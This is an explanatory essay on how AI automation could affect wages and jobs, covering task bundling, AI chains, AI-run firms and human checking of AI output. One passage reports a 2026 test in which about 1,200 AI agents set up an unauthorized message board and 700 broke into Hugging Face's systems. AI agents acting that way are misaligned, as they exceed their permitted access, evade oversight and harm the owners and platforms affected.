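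In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek attributes high wages to the scarcity of labor. Living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution, when labor became the bottleneck. AI could end that scarcity by letting companies manufacture labor. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), he warns that people's *terms of trade*, meaning how much they can buy with what they sell, could get significantly worse.

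We are a long way from running out of most resources. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. They also argue that the Earth's crust contains enough rare-earth metals, as long as there is energy to mine and refine them. But an automated economy could use up a large surplus quickly. If energy use grew by 18% a year, as output does in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, it would increase 5,000-fold in about 51 years. Local shortages of land and electricity could come much sooner.

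The limit on data centers' energy use that Smith discussed with Newman would make AI scarcer and leave more energy for everything else.

The exponents from the earlier example (0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land) show what a cap on AI might do. Suppose that without a cap, labor and capital both grow tenfold, and that with one, labor only doubles while other capital still grows tenfold.

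| | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 7.9 times today's | 21% lower than today's |
| Cap on AI | 3.0 times today's | 51% higher than today's |

The cap nearly doubles wages but cuts output by more than half. Without a cap, a government could make workers just as well off by taxing 5.4% of the larger output and giving them the money, as long as the tax didn't reduce output much. The case for a cap is stronger if people doubt that governments would keep making those payments. Korinek and Suh find a similar trade-off when they model slower automation, which can help workers a lot but gives up a growing fraction of output.

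Smith's Noahpinion post *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* argues that strictly limiting AI's physical resources would be good in the long run, but that doing it now would cut off the main source of American growth. It predicts that many people would lose their jobs and that retirement savings would shrink.

### Wages and welfare

Barnett is broadly optimistic about how well people will live, even though he expects wages to eventually fall below subsistence. People could get by on investments, government payments and charity. But he doesn't rule out that they could lose their property through expropriation or violent revolution, which would make it hard for them to survive on wages alone.

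In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, modest savings could replace a lot of lost pay. Under the paper's settings, savings earn about 6% a year at the start and 40% once wages have collapsed. Someone whose pay drops from $60,000 to $21,000 would break even with about $115,000 invested in the right assets, while someone with no savings would be $39,000 a year poorer.

Savings help less if land or minerals limit economic growth. In that version of the model, the return on capital eventually settles at about 4% a year after depreciation, so $115,000 would bring in only $4,600 a year. Ordinary savings would protect people best in the scenarios where wages fall least. In the other scenarios, who owned the land and minerals would matter more.

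If natural resources still earned 5% of income after output had grown twentyfold, their owners would receive as much as the whole economy earns today. A government that taxed most of this could, in principle, pay everyone close to today's average income, although people would spend some of the money on more expensive food and housing. Taxing land wouldn't reduce the amount available.

Trammell expects most people to live mainly on investments or redistribution after full automation, even if wages rise. He thinks full automation could make incomes more equal. Governments now tolerate inequality partly because high taxes can discourage productive people from working, but robots don't need to be motivated. Another commenter on his post, like Thompson and colleagues, worried about the political power of AI's owners and feared that it could affect the welfare state.

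## Jobs as bundles of tasks that are hard to separate

The hiring rule compares people and machines one task at a time, but firms mostly hire people for whole jobs, and most jobs mix several kinds of work. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) sorted about 19,000 tasks from a US database into 38 kinds and used a language model to estimate how people in each occupation divide their working time. By this estimate, one kind of task takes up more than half of working time in only 2% of occupations.

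Some economists argue that machines could be better than people at many tasks without eliminating the jobs that include them. The economist Luis Garicano writes in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* that "labour markets price jobs, not tasks". One argument is that if machines do part of a job well, the person has more time for the rest, and that work becomes more valuable. Another is that splitting a job between a person and a machine may cost more than the machine saves.

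### How automation can make a worker more valuable

In 1986, the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The economist Michael Kremer later named a theory of production after the seal. In his theory, one badly done step can ruin all the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to jobs. In its model, a job's output is the qualities of its tasks multiplied together, and a worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among the tasks.

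*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* sets out the algebra. A person who divides *h* hours equally among *n* tasks does each one at a quality of *a × h / n*, where *a* is the quality that an hour of work adds. If machines of quality *θ* take over *k* of the tasks, the person can spend all *h* hours on the others, and

*output = θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n − k)*

Suppose a consultant produces reports by gathering data, analyzing it, writing it up and presenting it to a client. The consultant works 8 hours a day, and each hour spent on a task raises its quality by 1. If the consultant spends 2 hours on each task, every task has a quality of 2, and output is the product of the four qualities, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16.

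Now suppose machines gather the data and write the report, also at a quality of 2. The consultant can spend 4 hours each on the analysis and the presentation, which raises the quality of both to 4. Output quadruples from 16 to 64 (2 × 2 × 4 × 4), even though the machines are no better at their tasks than the consultant was. Gans and Goldfarb call this gain from spending more time on fewer tasks the "focus" mechanism. If the machines were half as good, output would be 16, the same as before.

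This is how automation can raise labor income. If a unit of output sells for $20, the consultant's work used to bring in $320 a day and now brings in $1,280. If the two machines rent for $100 a day each, $1,080 is left after paying for them. Firms that compete for consultants will bid up their pay.

Each consultant now does the work of four, though, so the firm may want fewer of them. It will hire more if lower prices attract more than four times as much business, but if demand doesn't grow, it can do without three out of four. The consultants who stay can therefore earn more even if many others lose their jobs.

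In the model, firms also automate in jumps. Suppose each machine rents for $460 a day. With one machine, output is about 38, which leaves the firm about $300 after rent, less than the $320 it had without any. With two machines, it has $360. So the firm automates either two tasks or none, and a small improvement in the machines can make it switch. Measures of *exposure* to AI, which add up the tasks in a job that AI could do, miss these effects because they treat each task separately. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such measures overstate how many people will lose their jobs when tasks depend on each other.

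### When the last task goes

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans suggests that the remaining tasks may be what limits the quality of the whole service, which would make the person doing them more valuable. But he warns that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation is a credible alternative.

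For example, suppose machines do all of the consultant's tasks except the presentation, so the consultant spends all 8 hours on it and reaches a quality of 8. The table compares this with having a machine give the presentation too.

| Quality of the machines | Output with the consultant | Output with machines only | What the consultant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 4 | 512 | 256 | 256 |
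| 6 | 1,728 | 1,296 | 432 |
| 7 | 2,744 | 2,401 | 343 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |
| 12 | 13,824 | 20,736 | −6,912 |

As the machines improve from 2 to 6, the consultant adds nine times as much output, though pay would rise by less than that if the price of a report fell. Once the machines reach 8, the consultant adds nothing and is worth only the $100 a day it would cost to rent a fourth machine. Rising pay in a partly automated job is therefore weak evidence that the job will last.

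Once the machines are much better, employing the consultant makes the reports worse. When machine quality is 12, the firm loses a third of its output, because one mediocre presentation lowers the value of three excellent pieces of work. Even if competition has cut the price of reports to what the machines cost, the firm would lose about $133 of output a day to save $100 in machine rent, so it wouldn't employ the consultant even for free.

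Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* cites the paper as another sign that labor's share of income is unlikely to collapse. That is reasonable as long as people do some of the tasks better than machines. If they do none of them better, the collapse is more complete, because the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others.

Firms also have a stronger incentive to automate the last task in a job than the earlier ones. In an example from *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, automating a task costs $10 million. If the job has 19 other tasks that only a person can do, the firm still has to employ someone. If the task is the only one left, automating it saves the entire salary. The article therefore expresses more concern about the roughly 3 million Americans who drive trucks, a job with a few core tasks, than about management consultants, whose jobs have at least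 seven or eight. A commenter on the article is gloomier about office workers, predicting that they will become more and more valuable and then quite suddenly lose that value.

### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks. AI can help a person with one of them, or it can do that task alone while the person does the other. The outcome depends on the cost of separating the tasks, which is low in a *weak* bundle and high in a *strong* one.

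Suppose a customer service agent costs a firm $30 an hour and spends 40 minutes of each hour on routine questions and 20 on delicate ones. AI can answer the routine questions for $2. But callers don't say which kind of question they have, so some calls have to pass between the AI and the agent, which takes time and annoys customers.

| Who answers an hour's worth of calls | Cost if handoffs cost $5 | Cost if handoffs cost $25 |
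|---|---|---|
| The agent | $30 | $30 |
| AI for routine questions, the agent for delicate ones | $17 | $37 |

When handoffs are cheap, the firm splits the job and needs only a third as much of the agent's time. The agent's share of the revenue falls, and employment falls too unless lower prices bring in many more customers. When handoffs are expensive, the agent stays on every call and AI can only assist. If that help lets the agent handle 50% more calls, the cost per call drops from $30 to $20.

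Silicon Continent describes several things that make a job hard to split. One is that a firm may not know in advance what a customer will need. A manager at a Chinese customer service firm, which had used a specialized AI model for two years, said that splitting the work would mean constantly switching between AI and people. Another is that workers learn things in one task that help them with the next, so a radiologist who has talked to the patient will read the scan better. It can also be hard to tell who caused a mistake when AI drafts a document and a person signs it, and banks, regulators and clients want someone to hold responsible.

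Context also keeps some simple tasks in highly paid jobs. Most professionals file their own travel expenses, even though their time is expensive, because only the traveler knows what each receipt was for (Autor and Thompson, 2025, *Expertise*).

Travel agents' work was a weak bundle because online booking made it easy to separate the search for flights and hotels from the rest. Silicon Continent reports that travel agent employment is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak, but average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano attributes this rise to the remaining agents moving upmarket and charging for planning. Some of it could also reflect low-paid agents leaving, which would raise the average even if no one's pay rose.

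AI could also reduce the cost of splitting jobs. If the cost of a handoff in the call center fell from $25 to $5, the agent would lose two thirds of the work even if AI got no better at answering questions. In a talk summarized in *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), Garicano calls unbundling, rather than automation, the real threat to workers because it leaves a "shell" of a job that many more people can do, which lowers pay.

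### Radiologists

Radiologists are the standard example of a strong bundle. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would make them obsolete within a decade. Since then, according to *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*, the number of radiologists in the United States has risen by 17% and their average salary has risen from about $350,000 to $570,000. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts the average at $520,000 in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015.

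Bundling only partly explains why radiologists' pay and employment have grown. Works in Progress points out that radiologists spend most of their time on things other than diagnosis, so a machine that reads scans replaces only a small part of the job. But it also reports that AI models do worse in hospitals than in benchmark tests, and that regulators and insurers are reluctant to accept fully autonomous ones. Poor performance in hospitals means machines weren't yet better at the task, and a legal barrier would protect radiologists even if their job were easy to split. We therefore can't infer from the growth in pay and employment how much protection comes from bundling.

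Jin Li, who helped develop the model of weak and strong bundles, also co-wrote a case study in which radiologists fared much worse. *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* (Gong, Li and Liu, 2026) describes iKang, a Chinese company that runs more than 150 medical centers and reads about 8 million images a year. Each center used to have two or three radiologists. AI now reads every scan first and marks suspicious areas. A radiologist, usually in one of 16 regional centers, then checks the marks and reads the rest of the image.

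iKang cut its radiologists from 400 to 160, so the average number of images per radiologist rose from 20,000 a year to 50,000. It estimates that AI halved the time needed to read a scan, which on its own would have let 200 people do the work. Pooling scans in regional centers and paying bonuses for extra readings probably account for the rest. Most of the radiologists who stayed were experienced, and iKang raised their basic salaries. Its total labor costs still fell.

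A radiologist's job at iKang was easier to split than one at a hospital because it consisted mostly of reading images, and a general physician then combined the findings with the patient's other results. The 160 remaining radiologists still contribute, because AI and a senior radiologist together make fewer mistakes than before. If AI could do as well alone, there would be no medical reason to keep them.

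### Which tasks the machines take

Computers took over many routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, but the two occupations then moved in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson estimate the changes between 1980 and 2018, with pay adjusted for inflation:

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Their hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
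| Inventory clerks employed | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Their explanation is that each job bundles expert tasks with simpler ones, and that a worker has to be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with problems that require training. Fewer people could do the job, so pay rose. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder tasks, such as working out prices, and left counting and stocking. More people could do that work, so pay fell.

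Autor and Thompson test this by comparing job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They measure expertise by the words in each description, on the theory that experts use rare words that belong to a particular field. Pay tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations that lost simple tasks, and the reverse happened in those that lost expert tasks. Lecture slides on the same research (Autor and Thompson, 2026) report that occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 17% more in 1980 and about 36% more in 2018. After adjusting for education, the differences are about 15% in 1980 and 19% in 2018.

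This is good evidence that counting automated tasks is a poor way to predict pay. It is less certain that a shortage of qualified people reduced the number of accounting clerks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that each clerk may have become so productive that employers needed fewer.

Automation can also help some workers in an occupation and hurt others. When AI processes documents, a lawyer who is best at document work loses, while a colleague who is better with clients gains. Freund and Mann project the same pattern for office jobs exposed to language models. In their model, the people who gain most are those who move into these jobs from elsewhere. They had stayed out because they were bad at the tasks that AI now does.

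### How firms redraw jobs

Firms choose which tasks to combine into a job, and they can regroup them later. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models this choice as a trade-off. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so a firm that gives simple tasks to an expert pays expert wages for simple work. But if someone else does the simple tasks, each person has to work out what the other has already done.

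Suppose a law firm's senior lawyer costs $200 an hour and a junior one costs $50. Researching a case takes 3 hours, so the senior lawyer could do it for $600. The junior lawyer would cost $150, plus $100 for the half hour the senior lawyer spends explaining the case and going over the findings. That makes $250, so the firm employs a junior.

Then the firm gets an AI system that does the research for $10, as long as someone who knows the case spends 15 minutes directing it. If the senior lawyer directs it, the research costs $60. If the junior directs it, the senior still has to spend half an hour explaining the case, and the total is over $120. The firm therefore gives the system to the senior lawyer and no longer needs the junior for research.

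The senior lawyer's knowledge of the case makes that job hard to split, and it also leaves the junior with nothing to do. Gans finds that protecting a bundle in this way can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert one that used to include the automated task. Something similar happened at iKang, although its senior radiologists also got raises, which Gans's model doesn't predict if the price of expertise stays the same.

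In other cases, the model predicts that machines will break jobs up. Operating a machine with a standard interface takes no inside knowledge, so a firm can separate the machine's task from the rest of the job. AI can also change jobs without automating any task. For example, if it could brief the junior lawyer on a case in two minutes, the senior lawyer might delegate more.

Freelance work offers some early evidence of this reshuffling. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares how people use ChatGPT with what clients post on Upwork. Between early 2023 and early 2025, postings for content writing, which people often do with ChatGPT, fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Video and animation grew by about a third relative to the rest of the marketplace. Of 63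 categories of work, 43 either had relatively high ChatGPT use and lost share or had relatively low use and gained share.

Projects that involve AI also combine tasks that clients rarely used to request together, so clients seem to be assembling new bundles of tasks for people. These projects have fixed-price budgets about 52% higher than those of other projects in the same category and month, but that may not mean higher hourly pay, because larger projects may take longer. The comparison also leaves out work that clients now do themselves with AI instead of posting.

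### If machines can do the whole job

In all of these models, people keep their jobs because they are still needed for something. Autor and Thompson explicitly assume that every occupation includes some simple tasks that machines can't do. That assumption no longer holds if machines are better and cheaper at every task.

Suppose AI can now also answer the call center's delicate questions, at equal or better quality, for another $2 an hour. It can then take every call for $4 an hour with no handoffs, so the firm can use AI without splitting the job. To keep the whole job, a human agent would have to cost the firm less than $4 an hour. An agent who handled only the delicate questions would save the firm $2 in AI costs but add at least $5 in the handoff costs that previously kept AI out of the job, so the firm wouldn't hire them at any wage.

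The benefits of learning can also shift from favoring workers to favoring machines. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, argues that firms bundle tasks because doing one makes a worker better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a bundle therefore brings little gain, since people keep doing some of them for practice. Automating the whole bundle brings much more, especially if machines also learn by doing and can cover a wider range of tasks than any one person. A machine that talks to the patient, reads the records and examines the scan would have the same advantage as a radiologist who does all three, plus whatever it had learned from other patients.

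A defender of the reply could say that machines can be better at each task without being better at the job. Suppose one AI system handles routine questions and another handles delicate ones, each for $2, but passing calls between them costs $27. The machines then cost $31 in total, while the agent costs $30. Firms that chain several AI systems together could face this problem. But keeping track of a conversation is also part of the agent's work, and the machines in this example do it badly, so the agent keeps the job because machines aren't yet better at everything.

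In *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, the economist Pedro Serôdio makes a broader case that people could keep working alongside AI that surpasses them at every cognitive task. Serôdio argues that firms hire employees because no contract can cover everything that might come up, and because only workers know how hard they are trying. A more intelligent manager wouldn't automatically know that. These reasons explain why a firm that needs a person's work might prefer an employee to a contractor, but they don't explain why the firm would need the person. Serôdio accepts that people would have no role if AI were a perfect substitute and cheaper at every task.

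He is more persuasive about timing. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign them around it, and reorganizing firms around AI could be slow too. That could keep people employed for years after machines became good enough to replace them. The delay would be shorter if AI were also better than people at redesigning firms.

People could still work separately from the machines. The consultant who makes a machine-run firm's reports worse can still do all four tasks alone and produce 16 units a day. But four machines of quality 12 produce 20,736 units for $400. If competition brings the price down to that cost, the consultant's day of work is worth 31 cents.

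## When machines run whole workflows and whole firms

If a job is hard to split, a machine that can do only part of it is of little use, and the person keeps the job. But once machines do most of such a job, a firm may also give them a task that a person would do better, because bringing in the person would interrupt the rest of the work. People could then lose work before machines are better at every task.

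### How a chain of AI steps leaves people out

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. The firm can also let AI do several steps in a row and have the worker check only the last one, which they call an *AI chain*. Their example is a data scientist whose job has five steps:

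1. Define the business question.
2. Find the data.
3. Build the analysis.
4. Draft a report.
5. Present the findings.

Suppose AI does steps 2 to 4. The data go straight into the analysis and the analysis goes straight into the report, so the data scientist sees only the draft report. Checking that draft takes the same time whether AI did one step or three. If the data scientist took back the analysis, AI's steps would no longer be consecutive, and someone would have to check the data as well as the report.

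The drawback of a long chain is that every step has to go right. If one check of the report takes *t* hours, and AI succeeds at the three steps with probabilities *q₂*, *q₃* and *q₄*, the expected time is

*t / (q₂ × q₃ × q₄)*

because the worker has AI repeat the whole chain until the report is acceptable.

The paper gives numbers for three linked steps. Applied to the data scientist, with the times in hours, they look like this:

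| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time using AI for this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the data | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Build the analysis | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Draft the report | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm picks the faster method for each step separately, the data scientist finds the data and builds the analysis by hand and uses AI only for the report, which takes 35.4 hours in total. If AI does all three steps in a chain, the chain succeeds only about 26% of the time, so it needs 3.9 attempts on average. But each attempt takes only 4 hours to check, for a total of 15.6 hours. The firm therefore gives the analysis to AI, even though, as a separate step, it takes the data scientist about half as long by hand as with AI.

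Most of the saving comes from skipping the separate 25-hour check of the data, which the chain makes unnecessary. The analysis goes to AI because it comes between the data and the report. If the data were already available, the data scientist would do the analysis by hand, because doing the analysis and the report separately takes 10.4 hours, while chaining them takes 14.8.

All this assumes that the final check catches every earlier mistake. But a report based on bad data can look good, so a firm may want a person to check the data first.

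The paper calls its general result, Proposition 1, the overturning of comparative advantage. However large a person's advantage at a step, some neighboring steps would make it cheaper to give that step to AI. If AI then becomes more reliable at the step or its neighbors, the step never goes back to the person. The proposition compares ways of arranging three steps with the rest of the workflow fixed, so it doesn't prove that AI would do the step in the best arrangement of the whole workflow.

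For the same reason, automation happens abruptly. In a version with only the analysis and the report, the firm gives the analysis to AI once AI gets it right about 42% of the time, even though checking the analysis on its own would still take longer than doing it by hand.

### Could lower pay win the work back?

Proposition 1 is a problem for hiring rules, such as Hendrickson's, that compare people and machines one task at a time. It is less of a problem for the broader idea that people find work if they are cheap enough. Demirer and colleagues treat AI as free to run, so the only cost in their model is the worker's time. A pay cut therefore lowers the cost of the chain and of work done by hand by the same percentage, and doesn't change which is cheaper.

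If compute has a price, wages matter again. Suppose each attempt costs $100 in compute, however many steps it covers. At $50 an hour, the chain costs about $1,170 and doing all three steps by hand costs $1,950. At $15 an hour, the chain costs $624 and doing the steps by hand costs $585, so the firm gives all three back to the data scientist. This wage ceiling applies to the three steps together instead of a single task, and it depends just as heavily on the price of compute. If an attempt costs $1, the data scientist has to work for less than 17 cents an hour to get the steps back.

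The order of the steps also affects how much work people keep. In another of the paper's examples, AI is fairly good at two steps out of four. If those two steps are next to each other, the firm chains them and the job takes 24.2 hours. If they alternate with steps that AI does badly, the firm uses no AI and the job takes 28 hours. Counting the tasks that AI can do would not reveal this difference.

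### Whether people already use AI in chains

Demirer and colleagues test the theory on two datasets. The first covers 872 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each job. They combine it with earlier ratings of which tasks AI could speed up and with Anthropic's data on which tasks people do with its chatbot, Claude. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order they're done, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, order them. The second dataset, from the American Productivity & Quality Center, has 13,482 steps in 525 groups. The center's members write down the steps of business processes, such as procurement, in the order they do them.

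| Prediction | Occupations | Business processes |
|---|---|---|
| The steps that AI does come in runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than chance | Average run of 1.16 steps, longer than chance |
| AI is more likely to do a step if it does the one before or after | 11 percentage points more likely, or 4 to 6 after allowing for the type of work or occupation | Too few similar steps to test |
| AI does less of the work where the steps that suit it are scattered | No clear effect | AI's share is 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of scatter |

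An effect of 4 to 6 points isn't trivial, since AI did only 13% of the tasks in the occupation data. But most runs were a single step long, so chains were still rare. The usage data are from 2025, and people may well give AI longer stretches of work now.

The weakest part of the evidence is the order of the tasks. A language model might put tasks on similar subjects next to each other, and AI tends to be good at similar tasks, so runs of tasks that AI does well could appear even if nobody works in that order. Demirer and colleagues shuffled the steps of 345 documented processes and asked GPT-5-mini to sort them. The rank correlation with the real order was 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. The model put 70% of neighboring pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. Its ordering is informative, but it has many errors for a theory that depends on which steps are neighbors.

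The business processes don't have this problem, but nobody recorded which of their steps AI does, so the researchers gave each step the label of the most similarly worded O\*NET task. Adjacent steps with similar wording could easily get the same label, which would also produce runs.

The evidence for the third prediction has weakened. In February 2026, Demirer and colleagues reported that AI did substantially less of the work in occupations where the tasks suited to it were scattered. By October they could no longer detect this pattern in the occupation data, only in the business processes. They also stress that all of these results are associations. AI might do two neighboring steps because the steps are alike, even if skipping the check between them saves nothing.

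### An economy of 14 workers

AI could also replace people by running firms that compete with human firms. *Organizing Intelligence* compares the two kinds of firm on *competence* and *coordination*. Competence is skill at the work itself, and it raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows.

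Imas and colleagues illustrate this with an economy of 14 people who write and document software:

| Workers | Coding skill | Writing skill | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 coders | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 6 writers | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 2 coordinators | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing skills:

*competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing)*

This formula penalizes weakness in either skill. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5.

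As a firm grows, its workers first gain by dividing up the work and then lose by having too many colleagues to keep track of. Output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

*1.75 / (1 − coordination) − 1*

The best firm size is 6 workers for a coordination of 0.75 and 34 for 0.95. Above 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker.

Before AI, the 14 people form two teams of seven. The specialists (coders and writers) earn 4.15 each and the coordinators earn 2.41 each, where 1 is the cost of running one copy of an AI. The reservation wage is 0.25. The table shows what happens when firms can also run unlimited copies of an AI.

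| Type of AI | AI's skill at both tasks | AI's coordination | Specialist wage | Coordinator wage | People with jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | About 13 |
| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

Minimal AGI is about as good as the average person working alone, so it performs worse than a balanced human team. Everyone keeps their job, but the AI firms increase the supply of software, which lowers its price from 0.30 to 0.20 and reduces wages. When AI becomes much better at the tasks but not at coordination, human coordinators earn more than specialists because they can make teams of very productive AIs work better. They lose that advantage once AI coordinates well. In the last row, both coordinators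 are out of work, and 0.25 is only what their time is worth to them outside a job.

The fall in the specialist wage from 4.15 to 0.27 partly reflects the choice of units. Dividing each wage by the price of the firms' output gives about 14 units in every row. As in Restrepo's model, the lower pay still buys as much of whatever AI makes cheap.

In the last row, AI is better than every person at coding, writing and coordination, yet all twelve specialists have jobs. They sell to a small market, where a giant AI firm couldn't sell enough to benefit from its size. A specialist there is worth about 0.27 of an AI copy, just above the reservation wage of 0.25.

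If the price of the specialists' output fell by just another 10%, they would be worth only 0.24 and would stop working. Imas and colleagues point out that the example describes AI around the threshold of superintelligence, and that they don't consider what would happen to jobs if AI improved further.

They also prove, more generally, that all firms use only machines if AI is better than any possible mix of people in every respect, including coordination, and renting a machine costs no more than the lowest wage people will accept. In the example, a machine costs four times that wage, so people can still be the cheaper choice.

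### Gradual and sudden job losses

To study how people lose their jobs, Imas and colleagues raise the reservation wage to 1, equal to the cost of an AI copy. They then improve the AI in two ways.

In one run, people and AI work together in the same firm. The AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. The firm gradually replaces its people, going from the equivalent of 4.6 specialists to none when the AI's skill reaches about 3.3.

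In the other run, the AI's skill stays at 4 and its coordination rises from 0.80. As coordination approaches 0.85, the twelve specialists are working in human-only firms of six and producing 13.8 units each. AI firms produce slightly less than that per copy, so the specialists are still worth hiring. When the AI's coordination passes about 0.852, AI firms produce more than 13.8 units per copy, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once.

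At that point, some people are still better than the AI at each task. Coders are better at coding (9 against 4), writers at writing, and coordinators, who have been out of work the whole time, at coordination (0.97 against 0.85). Human teams also have higher competence (5 against 4). The AI firms win because they can grow to about 11 copies before coordination becomes a problem, while human firms do best with six people. So in this model, people can lose every job well before machines are better at every task.

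Whether job losses are gradual or sudden depends on how well people and machines work together. If a mixed team does better than the average of an all-human team and an all-machine team, firms gradually reduce their share of human workers. If it does worse, people and machines work in separate firms, and the human firms survive only until the machine firms become cheaper. An economy can move from the first situation to the second as AI improves, so job losses that start slowly may later become sudden.

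The sudden collapse also depends on the reservation wage, the lowest pay specialists would accept. An AI firm with a coordination of 0.90 produces 15.6 units per copy by the formula for output per worker, so a specialist is still worth about 0.88 of a copy. Specialists who would work for 0.25 would take a modest pay cut and keep working.

All these numbers are illustrative, and Imas and colleagues say their scenarios aren't forecasts. They think present AI is strong on competence and weak on coordination. One estimate they cite implies that doubling the number of AI agents working together raises output by only about 40% to 60%, although it doesn't count the value of finishing sooner. They also report that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than other startups of the same age, which is consistent with AI being good at tasks but not yet at running large organizations.

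Imas and colleagues also cite a cybersecurity test in July 2026, in which about 1,200 AI agents set up an unauthorized message board and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They count this as a breakdown because the agents weren't doing their assigned tasks. But it also suggests that large groups of agents can already coordinate, even if not on what their owners want.

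### Who would check the machines' work?

Demirer and colleagues assume that a person always checks the end of the chain, but nothing in their chaining model explains why it has to be a person. If a machine could instruct the AI and check the report, the data scientist's 15.6 hours would drop to zero.

Cheap AI work could still create a lot of checking for people to do. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models a case where machines can do part of the checking and the rest takes human time, which is limited. Suppose ten people work a total of 400 hours a week and spend six minutes on each report, checking the parts that machines can't. They can check 4,000 reports a week. If AI increases the number of reports to 40,000, the firm needs 100 checkers or has to let most reports through without a full check. But if machines learn to check the remaining parts too, the firm needs no human checkers,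 however many reports there are.

Firms may not hire the extra 90 people even before then. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that as automation gets cheaper and expert time stays scarce, firms come under pressure to use work that nobody has checked, and hidden risks build up. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, checking becomes a recognized profession with its own status and pay. A firm that cares only about cost would choose the other, in which AI systems check each other and people review only decisions that are uncertain or have serious consequences.

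The best technical reason to keep people is that they make different mistakes from machines. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that an AI system checking its own work can't detect the errors it makes consistently. A person might catch some of those errors despite being less accurate overall.

Suppose 10 reports in 10,000 contain a serious error and a machine finds 9 of them. A person who spends three minutes on each report needs 500 hours to read them all. If that person has an even chance of finding the remaining error, the work is worth 50 cents an hour to the firm when the error would cost it $500, and $1,000 an hour when the error would cost it $1 million.

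So checking could be very well paid where mistakes are expensive, but only if no other machine can find the tenth error for less. The firm could try an AI system from another developer, which might miss different errors. If people can find an error that every AI system misses, machines aren't yet better at every task.

An even chance is also optimistic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors, so checking can become more expensive as AI gets more accurate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. The survey concluded that people largely can't do the required oversight, and that the policies can create a false sense of security.

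Another argument for human checkers is about responsibility. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* argues that even perfect checking by AI wouldn't be enough in high-stakes fields, because someone has to understand the work and accept responsibility for it. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that if a person is accountable, handing the checking to AI produces another result to check, so a human has to do the last check.

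This argument would still apply even if machines were better at every kind of checking. But it depends on laws and customs that hold a person responsible, and these may not create many jobs. Suppose the law requires an engineer to approve each of 1,000 bridge designs a year. If a signature is enough and takes a minute, that is about 17 hours of work a year. If the law requires the engineer to spend 20 hours going through each design, it is full-time work for about ten people, whether or not they ever find a mistake the machines missed.

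## Work that people want done by people, and new kinds of work

Customers can insist that a person do the work, just as laws can require it. Someone who buys a ticket to a tennis final wants to see people play, so a machine that plays better isn't a substitute. Uniform dominance, the assumption that machines are better and cheaper at every task, is easiest to doubt for tasks like this one and for tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

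### Can a machine win a human race?

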